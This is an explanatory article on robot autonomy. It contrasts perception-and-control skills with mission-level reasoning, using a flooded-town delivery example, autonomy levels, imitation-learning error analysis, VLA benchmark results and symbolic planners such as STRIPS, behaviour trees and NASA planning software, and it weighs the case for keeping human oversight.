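# Mission-level reasoning in robots and the limits of removing human oversight

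## What a mission asks of a robot

Robot autonomy is a robot's ability to sense its surroundings and act toward a goal without direct human guidance. Engineers pursue it for factories, roads, homes, hospitals, disaster areas and battlefields. Robots now see and move well and carry out many single actions on command, but they still can't reliably complete long jobs whose goals and conditions change along the way.

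A common explanation is that long missions need human-like reasoning, that robots lack it, and that people must therefore remain able to oversee them. This explanation bears on how much supervision the operators of delivery robots, rescue machines and weapons can safely withdraw. It depends on a distinction between two abilities. Perception-and-control autonomy is the ability to sense the surroundings and move through them, or handle objects, without a person steering. Mission-level reasoning is the ability to decide what to do next, and why, given the whole goal, its limits and what has happened so far.

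### Sensing, deciding and acting

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes autonomy as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns raw signals from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into information about nearby objects and surfaces. It combines these observations over time to estimate where it is and what surrounds it, and uses the estimate to choose what to do. It then converts the choice into a path its body can follow, while feedback to the motors corrects for disturbances. The action changes what the sensors pick up next.

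In a working robot, this is a network of components running at different speeds. Gammelli and colleagues give typical figures for a small four-rotor drone. Object detection runs at about 30 camera frames a second, a three-dimensional map updates twice a second, a planner produces ten paths a second, and a flight controller makes 200 corrections a second. None of these figures covers deciding whether the drone should still be flying to the same place, even though it can stay exactly on course toward someone who no longer needs it.

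*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that use large AI models, adds reflection to the loop. After each action, the robot compares the expected result with the observed one, then continues, tries again, changes the plan, looks for more evidence or hands control to a person. Recovery depends on this step because a robot has to notice a failure before it can change its next attempt. According to the survey, a robot that performs many steps without making this comparison is only executing a sequence.

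*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) defines a skill as a programmed action that a robot can execute, a task as a simple behaviour that combines skills, and a mission as a coordinated set of tasks that serves the robot's overall objective. In one of its examples, the mission is to serve customers, delivering coffee is a task, and grasping an object is a skill. To grasp a cup, the robot must also move its arm, which requires calculating the joint angles that bring the hand to the cup.

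Failure means something different at each layer. A movement fails when the hand misses the cup, a skill when the cup slips, and a task when the coffee reaches the wrong table. A mission can fail even when every task succeeds, for instance if the robot brings coffee to the right table after the people there have left, while others are still waiting for theirs.

Goals may change while the mission stays the same. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has the same mission on a highway and in a city centre but different specific goals. The paper separates transient goals, such as reaching a destination, from invariant goals, which are limits that must hold throughout. Real instructions are rarely this clear. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists vaguely or incompletely stated mission goals, quality goals that change or conflict during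 the work, and missions that make each other unachievable because they share a space.

The boundary between tasks and missions is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, point out that driving separates well into levels, because choosing a route requires looking far ahead but driving to the next intersection requires much less foresight. Handling objects is harder to divide this way, since putting a box of sugar in a pantry may require rearranging a shelf, and a robot that sets things down in front of the pantry door blocks its own way. So a single household task can require some of the foresight that people associate with missions.

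### Three clinics in a flooded town

In an invented example, a ground robot leaves a depot in a flooded town with medical supplies for three clinics. Some medicines must stay cold, and the robot must keep out of deep water and must not push against people. On the way to the first clinic, it meets a barrier across a bridge. After the first delivery, the second clinic cancels its order. On the last street before the third clinic, a crowd blocks the way.

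Much of this calls for perception. The robot has to recognise the barrier, judge where the road disappears under water, and tell a standing person from a parked motorcycle. It also needs control to drive across debris without tipping the load, turn in a narrow lane, and stop short of a child who steps out. These demands recur every second, and the delivery may involve thousands of small corrections.

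The demands on mission-level reasoning are few by comparison, and they arise at particular moments. At the bridge, the robot must choose among detours, and the shortest may use up all the time the medicines can stay cold. Visiting the clinics in a different sequence may be better. When the second clinic cancels its order, the robot is left with an unassigned load. It could carry the load back, offer it to the third clinic, or keep it on board in case the second clinic changes its mind. For any of these, it needs a correct task state, which is a record of what it has done, what remains and which rules still apply.

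The crowd is the hardest case because it combines all three demands. Cameras can show forty people in the road, but the right response depends on whether they are queueing for the clinic, protesting, or waiting for a rescue boat. Even a robot that drives flawlessly would still have to decide whether to wait, ask someone to let it through, look for another entrance, or call the clinic and have a nurse walk out to meet it.

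### Six levels of autonomy

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* sorts robots by how much of such work they take over and what remains for the person.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0: direct teleoperation | Turns a person's movements directly into joint commands | Controls every movement in real time |
| L1: assisted primitives | Executes one skill at a time | Breaks the job into skills and commands them in order |
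| L2: closed-set autonomy | Completes one predefined task in a controlled setting | Keeps the robot in sight, ready to take over at once |
| L3: conditional autonomy | Follows ordinary language through a job of several steps, under moderate variation | Need not watch continuously, but must step in on request within a set time |
| L4: high domain autonomy | Completes long jobs within its domain, checking and correcting its own work | Manages missions and deals with reported exceptions, with no physical help on site |
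| L5: full general autonomy | Works in open surroundings with human-level common sense and goes on learning | States goals and preferences, and needs no technical knowledge |

At L3, the robot in the flooded town could stop at the bridge and ask what to do, and somebody would have to answer in time. An L4 robot would find the detour itself, confirm each delivery, and report the crowd as an exception if it could not resolve the problem. The survey places today's generalist robots at L3. These robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For L4, the survey finds no evidence in the literature it covers of sustained, unattended operation across a broad, explicitly validated domain.

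Each of those qualifiers matters. Gammelli and colleagues list Waymo's self-driving cars and Starship's delivery robots among the autonomous machines already in use, but each does only one kind of job, so neither has the breadth the survey looked for. The survey also argues for its own research programme, which is a reason to stress how far current systems fall short. Still, one well-documented deployment of the right kind would overturn the finding.

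*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, urged the department to abandon ladders like this one, which sort systems into levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of such levels and concluded that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from the division of work between computer and operator. The levels also implied that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a person may have to approve one function while the computer runs another, so a system can be at several levels at once.

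In *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of different robots, the robots act on their own where they can. An operator can take more control by sending one robot to a particular spot or triggering a prepared behaviour, and can take still more by driving the robot remotely. The level of autonomy therefore depends more on the moment in the mission than on the robot. Read this way, the L0 to L5 scale is still useful as a description of what the operator must be ready to do.

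*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a scale, T0 to T5, for how strongly and over what range of conditions developers can justify trust in a robot's abilities. On this account, greater intelligence alone does not justify less supervision. A robot with a very general model may remain at T1 or T2 if its monitoring, its fallback behaviour or the evidence about it is weak, while a narrow industrial machine may support a T4 claim within a tightly limited and thoroughly tested domain.

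### Where the claim comes from

The idea that reasoning is the missing part has a military history. In 2012, the Defense Science Board observed that the armed forces used autonomy mostly at the level of the vehicle, for functions such as navigation. It named two main challenges for ground robots in combat. The first was crossing terrain, which depended on mechanical ability, pattern recognition and problem solving. The second was using force within the rules of engagement, which it considered a "higher order, biomimetic cognitive skill", meaning one modelled on living minds. Despite these challenges, the board thought that the services underused the autonomy they already had, and that people and machines did best in combination.

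Swett, Hahn and Llorens (2021) put the claim more sharply in *Designing Robots for the Battlefield*. Their chapter describes the work of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that serves the US military. They credit machine learning with great gains in object recognition and language translation, but say that joining such pattern recognition to "robust human-like reasoning remains a fundamental challenge".

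They had several reasons for this. The most advanced reasoning systems in the field ran on if-then rules that programmers had fixed before deployment. Weak perception left those systems short of context, and their perception errors made their errors of judgement worse. AI systems also struggled to predict how their actions would change their surroundings, which made it hard to compare actions on legal or ethical grounds. Swett and colleagues note that even games as complex as chess and Go leave out much of the uncertainty of real decisions, so success at them offered little reassurance.

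The chapter's risk assessment explicitly assumed that AI with human-level perception, understanding of context and abstract reasoning would not arrive within a decade. The chapter also refers to mid-2019 as a future date, so the technology it describes is more than seven years old. Its account of reasoning as a list of fixed rules is out of date. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes large general-purpose models, trained on broad data, that take a complex instruction and write a program on the spot to call a robot's perception tools and motor skills.

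The laboratory's own work shows that machines can now do some of the reasoning that the 2021 chapter found missing. In an August 2024 article from Johns Hopkins APL, its researcher Corban Rivera described current robots as "closer to a remote-controlled car than an autonomous vehicle". By April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Training Robots to Plan and React Like Humans*, the laboratory was using AI to help robots interpret unstructured surroundings and plan in them. In September 2025 it demonstrated a planner, built with Microsoft, that used large language models to direct a mixed team of robots. Told to search an area for a cold bag, the planner had to choose the robot with a thermal camera, move it into position and have it measure the bag's temperature. Johns Hopkins APL called this an initial proof of concept, and the demonstration doesn't establish how often the planner succeeds.

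### The claim as an argument

Stripped of its date, the claim has four steps:

1. Complex missions produce situations that nobody planned for.
2. Handling those situations takes general, human-like reasoning.
3. Robots lack that reasoning, or cannot use it reliably in the places where they act.
4. So a person must remain able to supply it.

Few roboticists would dispute that missions bring surprises. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give a formal reason why designers cannot prepare for all of them. They describe a robot's software as a policy π, a rule that maps everything the robot has sensed and done so far to its next action. The designer wants the policy that maximises

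Σ_w V(π, w) P(w)

where w is a possible world the robot might meet, P(w) is the probability of meeting it, and V(π, w) is the value of running the policy there. The trouble lies in the number of worlds. Suppose the flooded town has only ten road links, each open or closed, and three orders, each standing or cancelled. That already makes 2^13, or 8,192, combinations, before anyone steps into the street.

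Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez conclude that a robot should do part of its reasoning after deployment, combining known facts and skills into a plan for the world it finds. This supports half of the second step, because it shows why prepared responses won't cover every situation. But a planning program that searches through combinations of actions may produce such a plan without resembling human thought.

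Gammelli and colleagues treat unforeseen situations as a reason to give robots more autonomy, because nobody can specify every situation in advance and robots cannot rely on continuous human supervision to resolve each one. Whether such situations favour autonomy or supervision depends on whether a person is available and whether that person would decide better than the robot.

Engineers can also avoid the need for general reasoning by removing surprises, which is an old approach. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a welding robot whose exact movements may vary, but which works in a factory arranged so that nothing unexpected reaches it. Outside the factory, engineers can limit surprises by setting operating limits, which are the places, conditions and jobs for which a robot has approval to act alone. These limits help in a hospital corridor, but engineers can control much less in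 a flooded town. The second step is therefore strongest for missions that nobody can narrow without giving up their purpose.

The third step combines two kinds of failure that need different remedies. If a robot cannot work out that the spare medicines should go to the third clinic, it needs a better model. But a better model may not help if the robot works this out and then drops the crate or loses the radio link to its planning computer. Evidence of the second kind of failure would still support keeping a person involved, but it would mean that the usual diagnosis, a lack of human-like reasoning, is wrong.

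The conclusion depends heavily on what "able" means. It is compatible with L4, where people still manage missions and handle exceptions, and it does not require a person to approve every action. But to be able to help, a person needs more than authority over the robot. They must also be reachable, understand the situation, and act before the chance has passed. An automatic safeguard, such as the onboard monitor that Swett and colleagues describe, can stop a robot from breaking a rule, but it will not decide what to do with the second clinic's medicines.

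### Two meanings of "human-like"

The argument also depends on what "human-like" means. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reserves "human-like" for thinking through processes comparable to people's, and uses "human-level" for thinking as well as people do. Either can occur without the other. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez aim for robots that can do anything a human can do, which is a standard of performance. They take some inspiration from human minds but would accept any design that met that standard.

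A solver can get a puzzle right without grasping the concept it was designed to test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 480 coloured-grid puzzles, each based on a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". The solver infers from a few examples the rule that transforms one grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model, which received the grids as numbers, solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73.0 per cent for people, who saw them as pictures. The researchers also asked for each rule in words and judged whether it used the intended concept. The models' rules did so considerably less often than people's.

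In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Given pictures instead of numbers, o3 solved only 5.6 per cent of the puzzles, or 29.2 per cent when it could also run Python programs. Yet a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures captured the right concept, so the score understated their ability. These models date from 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to the abilities of late-2026 models. Examining a model's rule remains more useful, because it shows when a right answer depends on a rule that will not work on new puzzles.

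Only results matter to the clinics. A nurse waiting for insulin has no reason to care whether the robot chose its detour as a human driver would. The process matters to anyone who must predict, before the robot sets out, how it will behave on streets where it hasn't been tested. Past success is good evidence if the robot's rule will hold there, and Gemini's rule held for every example it had seen. The second step of the argument is therefore easiest to defend as a requirement for human-level results across unforeseen situations. Human-like processes are one possible reason to expect such results.

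## How robots see and move without being steered

A robot has perception-and-control autonomy if it can enter an unfamiliar kitchen, find the dirty dishes and put them in the sink with nobody steering its arms or wheels. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence demonstrated this in homes that were not in the robot's training data. The robot ran on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Newer models exist, but π0.5 remains a good example because developers still widely use it as a base for their own models, as Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues note in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

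### From camera images to movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with two arms, a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras. Its model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and measurements of the robot's body, including its joint angles. The model first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the base. Simple controllers drive the motors toward these targets, which change 50 times a second. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.

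The two stages correspond to two probabilities:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

Here o is what the robot observes, g is the instruction, s is the subtask and a is the action chunk. The instruction g doesn't appear in the first factor, so it affects the movements only through the subtask. If the instruction includes a warning that the plate is cracked but the subtask is just "pick up the plate", the arm moves as it would for any plate.

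After executing some or all of the chunk, the robot takes new images and starts again. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a policy built on π0.5 that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of simulated household chores. The policy predicted 30 movements at a time, executed the first 26, and used the last four to make a smooth transition to the next prediction. It usually compressed the 26 movements into 20 control steps, so the robot acted for about two-thirds of a second between predictions.

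In *Openpi Comet*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several chunk lengths on the task of turning on a radio. The robot never succeeded with chunks of 8 movements, but succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts with 32 and in 25 per cent with 50. They concluded that a chunk has to reach far enough ahead to anticipate what comes next, but not so far that control becomes unreliable.

In three real homes, Black and colleagues had robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, which took about two to five minutes per job. The robots did consistently well on a measure that gave credit for each completed step. In a separate test in mock homes, a human expert chose the subtasks instead of the model, and the robot did no better. So the model's choice of subtasks probably wasn't what limited the robot's performance on chores like these. But the model sometimes opened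 and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, and Black and colleagues say it would need more memory for tasks such as keeping track of where objects are stored.

### Learning from demonstrations

π0.5 learned its movements by imitation. In imitation learning, people typically steer a robot through a job while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training then adjusts the network until, for a recorded observation and instruction, it gives a high probability to the movement the person made. Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Even so, 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web.

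Often more than one movement is right. People may pick up a mug with either hand, and a network that averaged their demonstrations would produce a movement that nobody made. Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into one plausible movement. In the notation of Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 paper, training mixes a demonstrated chunk a with noise ε:

x_t = tε + (1 − t)a

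The mixture is just the demonstrated movement when t is 0 and pure noise when t is 1. The network receives the mixture together with the images and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the demonstrated movement a to the noise ε. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. π0.5 takes ten steps. Different noise samples may lead to different movements, such as a left-handed or right-handed grasp.

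### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

A VLA usually starts from a model trained on images and text, and its robot training teaches it only to produce the right movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the world-action model, which starts from a model trained to generate video. Developers train it to predict future camera images as well as movements, so it also learns from how objects fall, slide or tip. In the notation of *EVO-WAM* (2026), a VLA predicts an action chunk A from its observations and instruction, while a world-action model predicts a pair (V, A), where V is a short video of what should happen as the robot carries out A.

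Developers combine video and movement prediction in several ways. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes systems that generate a video first and then work out the movements that would produce it, and others that generate both at once. Some systems predict images only during training. One of these, Fast-WAM, skips image prediction at run time to test whether imagining the future helps the robot as it works. According to *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026), most of the gains in the Fast-WAM experiments came from the video training. If that holds more widely, the main benefit is a better sense of physics, and the robot is not choosing between imagined futures.

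World-action models are already competitive. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes one that took second place in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge. But a video of a single action chunk covers only the next moment. It may show that a crate is about to slide off the robot in the flooded town, but not that the second clinic will cancel its order.

### Why good skills do not add up to a good mission

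A mission's horizon is the number of skills that must succeed for the mission to be completed. If each skill succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a mission with horizon n succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that gets each skill right 95% of the time would therefore complete a 50-skill mission only about 8% of the time.

If a robot notices and repairs a share r of its failures, its chance of getting past each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the chance becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, so the robot gets stuck on an average of one step in 100 instead of one in 20.

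| Success per skill | 10 skills | 50 skills | 50 skills, 80% of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

A robot that completes each skill with probability p = 0.95 would have to repair about 96 per cent of its failures to finish a sequence of 50 skills in nine out of ten attempts.

This arithmetic assumes that the skills are independent, but in practice one skill can succeed in a way that makes the next one fail. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet where they belonged. Both grasps succeeded, but the robot then had no hand free to open the door. Qu and colleagues call this the skill-chaining problem, and training a separate policy for each subtask does not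 solve it.

Shared causes can also make long missions succeed more often than the formula predicts. A robot that never failed in half of all houses and succeeded at 90 per cent of skills in the other half would average 95 per cent. It would still complete about half of its 50-skill missions, nearly all in the easy houses. Something similar may happen in BEHAVIOR, where Rasouli and colleagues found that the winner's results leaned toward complete success or complete failure in about half of the cases.

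Skills also differ in difficulty. Larchenko and colleagues found that the tasks their 2025 policy never completed usually contained one tricky step, such as a very precise movement. They did not think task length itself was a fundamental obstacle. Under the formula, a single skill with a 10 per cent chance of success limits the whole mission to at most 10 per cent, however good the others are.

The recovery term has a similar weakness, since a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Black and colleagues list unfamiliar drawer handles as a persistent difficulty for π0.5, and pulling again will not help if the robot has misjudged how the handle works. A second attempt may also be impossible, for example if the robot drops a glass and it breaks.

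Still, robots can recover from some errors with a simple rule. The demonstrations for the 2025 challenge contained almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper after closing it on empty air, so a robot that missed a grasp often got stuck. The winners added a rule, which involves no reasoning about the mission, that opens the gripper if it has closed at a stage where no demonstration for that task had it closed. In a small test of 39 attempts at 13 tasks, the rule raised the Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of goal conditions met, by a factor of 2.2.

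### Drifting away from the training data

The stuck gripper is an example of a wider problem with imitation. The person in the demonstrations rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. If a policy moves the hand slightly too far left, the camera image differs slightly from those in its training data. The next movement is then a little more likely to be wrong, and another error can take the robot even further from the situations in the recordings.

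If a policy trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts by itself. Each step is a single control decision, and one skill may need hundreds of them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this classic result and credits it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

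*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, T, by assuming that a policy never recovers from its first mistake. If ε is the chance of a first mistake at each step, the chance that it comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then makes a mistake on all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. The expected total is about εT²/2 when mistakes are rare. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the policy makes about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it could recover from each one. Doubling the number of steps to 200 raises the average to about 19.

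Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single error. However, the method requires an expert to keep supplying corrections.

Later work shows that error growth with the square of T is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of plain imitation can also grow in proportion to T, without an expert on call. Among other conditions, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation, the learner must use one policy for all steps, and the error must be measured in a suitable way.

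The theory is less comforting for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such results assume a learner can match the expert's choices exactly, which is feasible for words or chess moves but not for joint angles. They proved that a smooth policy that always gives the same output for the same input can make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. Action chunks and diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, reduced the problem in their simulations, so these techniques may help for a reason beyond smoothness and the choice between left and right hands. Varied demonstrations also help, but if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

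The BEHAVIOR demonstrations varied little. When an operator failed at a step, the simulator returned to the start of that step and removed the failure from the recording. Larchenko and colleagues report that small departures from these idealised paths often made their 2025 policy freeze or move at random. Training on all 50 tasks together produced some recovery behaviour, such as picking up fallen objects, that single-task training did not.

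A policy can also go wrong in a familiar scene. In the radio task, the robot holding the radio at the start looks almost the same as the robot putting it back at the end, and a policy that acts on the current image alone confuses the two. The 2025 winners gave their model a very simple form of task state. They had it estimate which stage of the task it had reached, and advanced it to the next stage when two of the last three estimates agreed.

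### Succeeding without using the instruction

A robot may score well on a test because it recognised the scene, without understanding what it had to do. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested for this using LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that typically pairs each arrangement of objects with one instruction. They left the objects where they were and changed the instruction, for example from putting a bowl on a plate to putting it on the stove. They also checked that each new task was physically possible.

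π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts on the 40 original tasks, but in 21.4 per cent on the 59 new ones. Its success rate was 29.3 per cent when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, and it failed in all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

More training helped only in narrow cases. Training on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75 to 90 per cent, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. A model trained on five new tasks and one original task succeeded on the new ones 28 per cent of the time, but this rate fell to 4 per cent when the training mix included all 40 original tasks.

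*LangForce* (2026) reports a more direct test on a different model. A version trained without instructions still completed 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a version that received them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the picture was usually enough to identify the task.

These results don't show that VLAs can't use language. When Black and colleagues asked π0.5 to pick named objects from a kitchen counter, it followed the instruction more often as its training data covered more homes. A likely explanation is that a network learns to use words when its training makes them necessary, and many robot datasets don't.

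The 2025 BEHAVIOR winners went further and removed the text prompt. Because the contest used the same 50 tasks for training and testing, they could give each task a learned code, a list of 2,048 numbers. As they note, this technically removes the language from a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Their 2026 entry kept the codes for its learned policy and extended them to 100 tasks. The method made sense for the contest, but such a policy can't receive an instruction that its developers didn't foresee, because it would have no code for, say, a message that the second clinic has cancelled.

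### What final-state scoring leaves out

BEHAVIOR checks which goal conditions hold when an attempt ends. If a robot has put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, it has met three of four conditions and gets a Q-score of 0.75. It gets the same score if it dropped one of the appliances on the way. By this standard, delivering a crate of refrigerated medicine to a clinic would count as a success even if the medicine got warm in transit.

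Rasouli and colleagues proposed a stricter score that withdraws credit for a condition if the robot dropped or mishandled the object, or left something like a bottle tilted by more than 30 degrees. The stricter score is 0.5 in the cabinet example. They reran the top two policies of 2025 on 20 tasks of moderate difficulty. The winner's average fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173.

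These small drops understate how much the robots mishandled objects. The winner did so in 17 of the 20 tasks, but often in attempts that had failed anyway and so had no credit to lose. The gap between the two scores could widen as policies get further through their tasks. It was already large when the runner-up rearranged a kitchen and its score fell from 0.200 to 0.050.

A second proposed score also covers things the robot should leave in place, such as a table or chopping board. It is harder to interpret because the robot earns points for objects it never disturbed. The winner received 0.389 for cooking cabbage despite meeting none of the task's goals.

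Eight robotics experts also watched 500 recorded attempts by the winning policy to find out what went wrong. Failed grasps affected more tasks than any other problem, and the robot often hit furniture or containers it wasn't handling. It also did things in the wrong order and occasionally mixed up whole tasks, putting a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. In their own review of 15 tasks, the winners likewise attributed about a third of failures to clumsiness in picking up and releasing objects, more than they attributed to errors in the order of steps.

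Even the failed grasps were only partly due to poor dexterity. Many involved books and other flat objects that the robot had to slide to the edge of the table before it could grip them.

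## Missions run from plans written in advance

A robot that can grasp and drive still needs a way to choose its next skill. Engineers have automated that choice for more than fifty years without general reasoning. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planning program for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Planning programs still represent actions in much the same way, and the method can handle most of the delivery in the flooded town.

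### A plan for the three clinics

A symbolic planner works with a list of facts, which together make up the state, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Three actions are enough for the delivery:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
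| Load a crate | Robot and crate are at the same place | Crate is on board | Crate is at that place |
| Drive from p to q | Robot is at p; road from p to q is open | Robot is at q | Robot is at p |
| Unload a crate at p | Robot is at p; crate is on board | Crate is at p | Crate is on board |

In symbols, the robot can carry out action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains all the preconditions of a. The action then produces a new state

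s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is the set of facts that become false and add(a) the set that become true. The planner searches for a chain of actions that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

The robot and three crates start at the depot. One open road runs over the bridge to clinic 1 and on to clinics 2 and 3, and a longer hill road links the depot directly to clinic 1. The goal is to deliver each crate to its own clinic. A planner that minimises distance finds a ten-action plan: load the three crates, drive to the bridge, drive to clinic 1, unload, drive to clinic 2, unload, drive to clinic 3, unload.

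When the robot reaches the barrier, its software deletes the fact that the road beyond the bridge is open, and the planner searches again from the current state. The new plan has seven actions, starting with the drive back to the depot and over the hill. When the second clinic cancels its order, an operator or a message-handling program removes one fact from the goal. The robot then passes that clinic with the crate still on board. The planner won't add a delivery of the spare medicine to the third clinic, because the goal no longer includes that crate.

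None of this requires understanding floods or medicine. If a programmer replaced every word in the table with a meaningless code, the planner would find the same plan.

### The same job as a behaviour tree

A planner orders the steps itself, whereas with a behaviour tree an engineer orders them in advance and adds responses to failures that seem likely. The technique came to robotics from video games. Many times a second, the robot's software runs through a hierarchy of checks and actions from the top, and each item returns "success", "failure" or "running" to the one above. A sequence runs its items in order and fails as soon as one fails, while a fallback tries its items in order and succeeds as soon as one succeeds.

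For the first crate, the tree could look like this:

- Deliver crate 1 (sequence)
  - Check that the order still stands
  - Get the crate on board (fallback)
    - Check whether it is already on board
    - Load it
  - Reach clinic 1 (fallback)
    - Check whether the robot is already there
    - Drive over the bridge
    - Drive by the hill road
    - Call the operator
  - Unload the crate

When the robot reaches the barrier, the action "drive over the bridge" fails and the robot tries the hill road. If the clinic cancels, the first check fails and the delivery stops, but only because an engineer anticipated cancellations.

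Each robot in *MOSAIC* ran a tree of this kind for its whole mission. Unless an operator was driving it, the robot picked the highest-scoring objective and claimed it so that no other robot would take it. It then ran the branch for that type of objective, recorded success or failure, and started again.

### Planning software in spaceflight

Spacecraft test the limits of written plans because radio delays often rule out steering from Earth. ASPEN, a planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, models a spacecraft's activities, including how long each takes and how much power and memory it needs. It can repair a flawed schedule one conflict at a time, for example by moving an activity that would overload the battery. A version called CASPER ran on board the Earth Observing-1 satellite. When other software found signs of an eruption or a flood in an image, CASPER rearranged the schedule to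 take more pictures. People had decided in advance that eruptions mattered and how the satellite should respond to them, even though nobody knew where the next one would be.

EUROPA, planning software from NASA's Ames Research Center, places activities on timelines and tracks the constraints between them. If the medicines can spend 90 minutes out of refrigeration, the drive takes at most 70 minutes and unloading takes at most 10, the robot must leave within 10 minutes of loading. Software of this kind updates that limit whenever another time changes. Mission planners used a tool built on EUROPA to prepare daily plans for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. They could move activities around while the software enforced the constraints.

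PLEXIL, a language that NASA Ames developed with Carnegie Mellon University, covers the next stage, carrying out a plan. Each step can have conditions for starting and ending, and an invariant that must hold throughout. For the drive to clinic 1, the invariant might be that the water stays below 20 centimetres. If it reaches that depth, the step fails and the plan moves to whatever response its writers included.

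Engineers can check such software because its assumptions are explicit. They can test a schedule against every power limit before sending it, or trace which step will follow a failure. Gilles Dowek, César Muñoz and Corina Păsăreanu defined PLEXIL mathematically and used a proof-checking program to show that it is deterministic, meaning that the same plan and the same sequence of outside events always lead to the same behaviour. No comparable proof exists for the choices of a large neural network.

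The checks cover only what engineers apply them to. In May 1999, NASA let an experimental system called Remote Agent plan for and control the Deep Space 1 probe. Part of the program began waiting for a signal just after the signal had arrived, so it kept waiting and the engine didn't shut off on schedule. Two years earlier, engineers had found the same kind of error in another part of the program by having a computer explore possible orders of events. A check can also confirm that a plan fits its model of the world when the model is wrong.

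### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose the robot reaches clinic 1 and unloads the crate. Every precondition has held, every action has succeeded, and the crate is where the goal requires. But the flood has cut the clinic's power, so the refrigerator is warm and the insulin spoils overnight.

The engineers could add a working refrigerator to the preconditions, but the next delivery might fail because the refrigerator is full, the only nurse with a key is away, or the clinic has moved its patients to a school. Nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends, a difficulty the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. One of his examples was a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe, which few people would think to rule out in the preconditions for driving.

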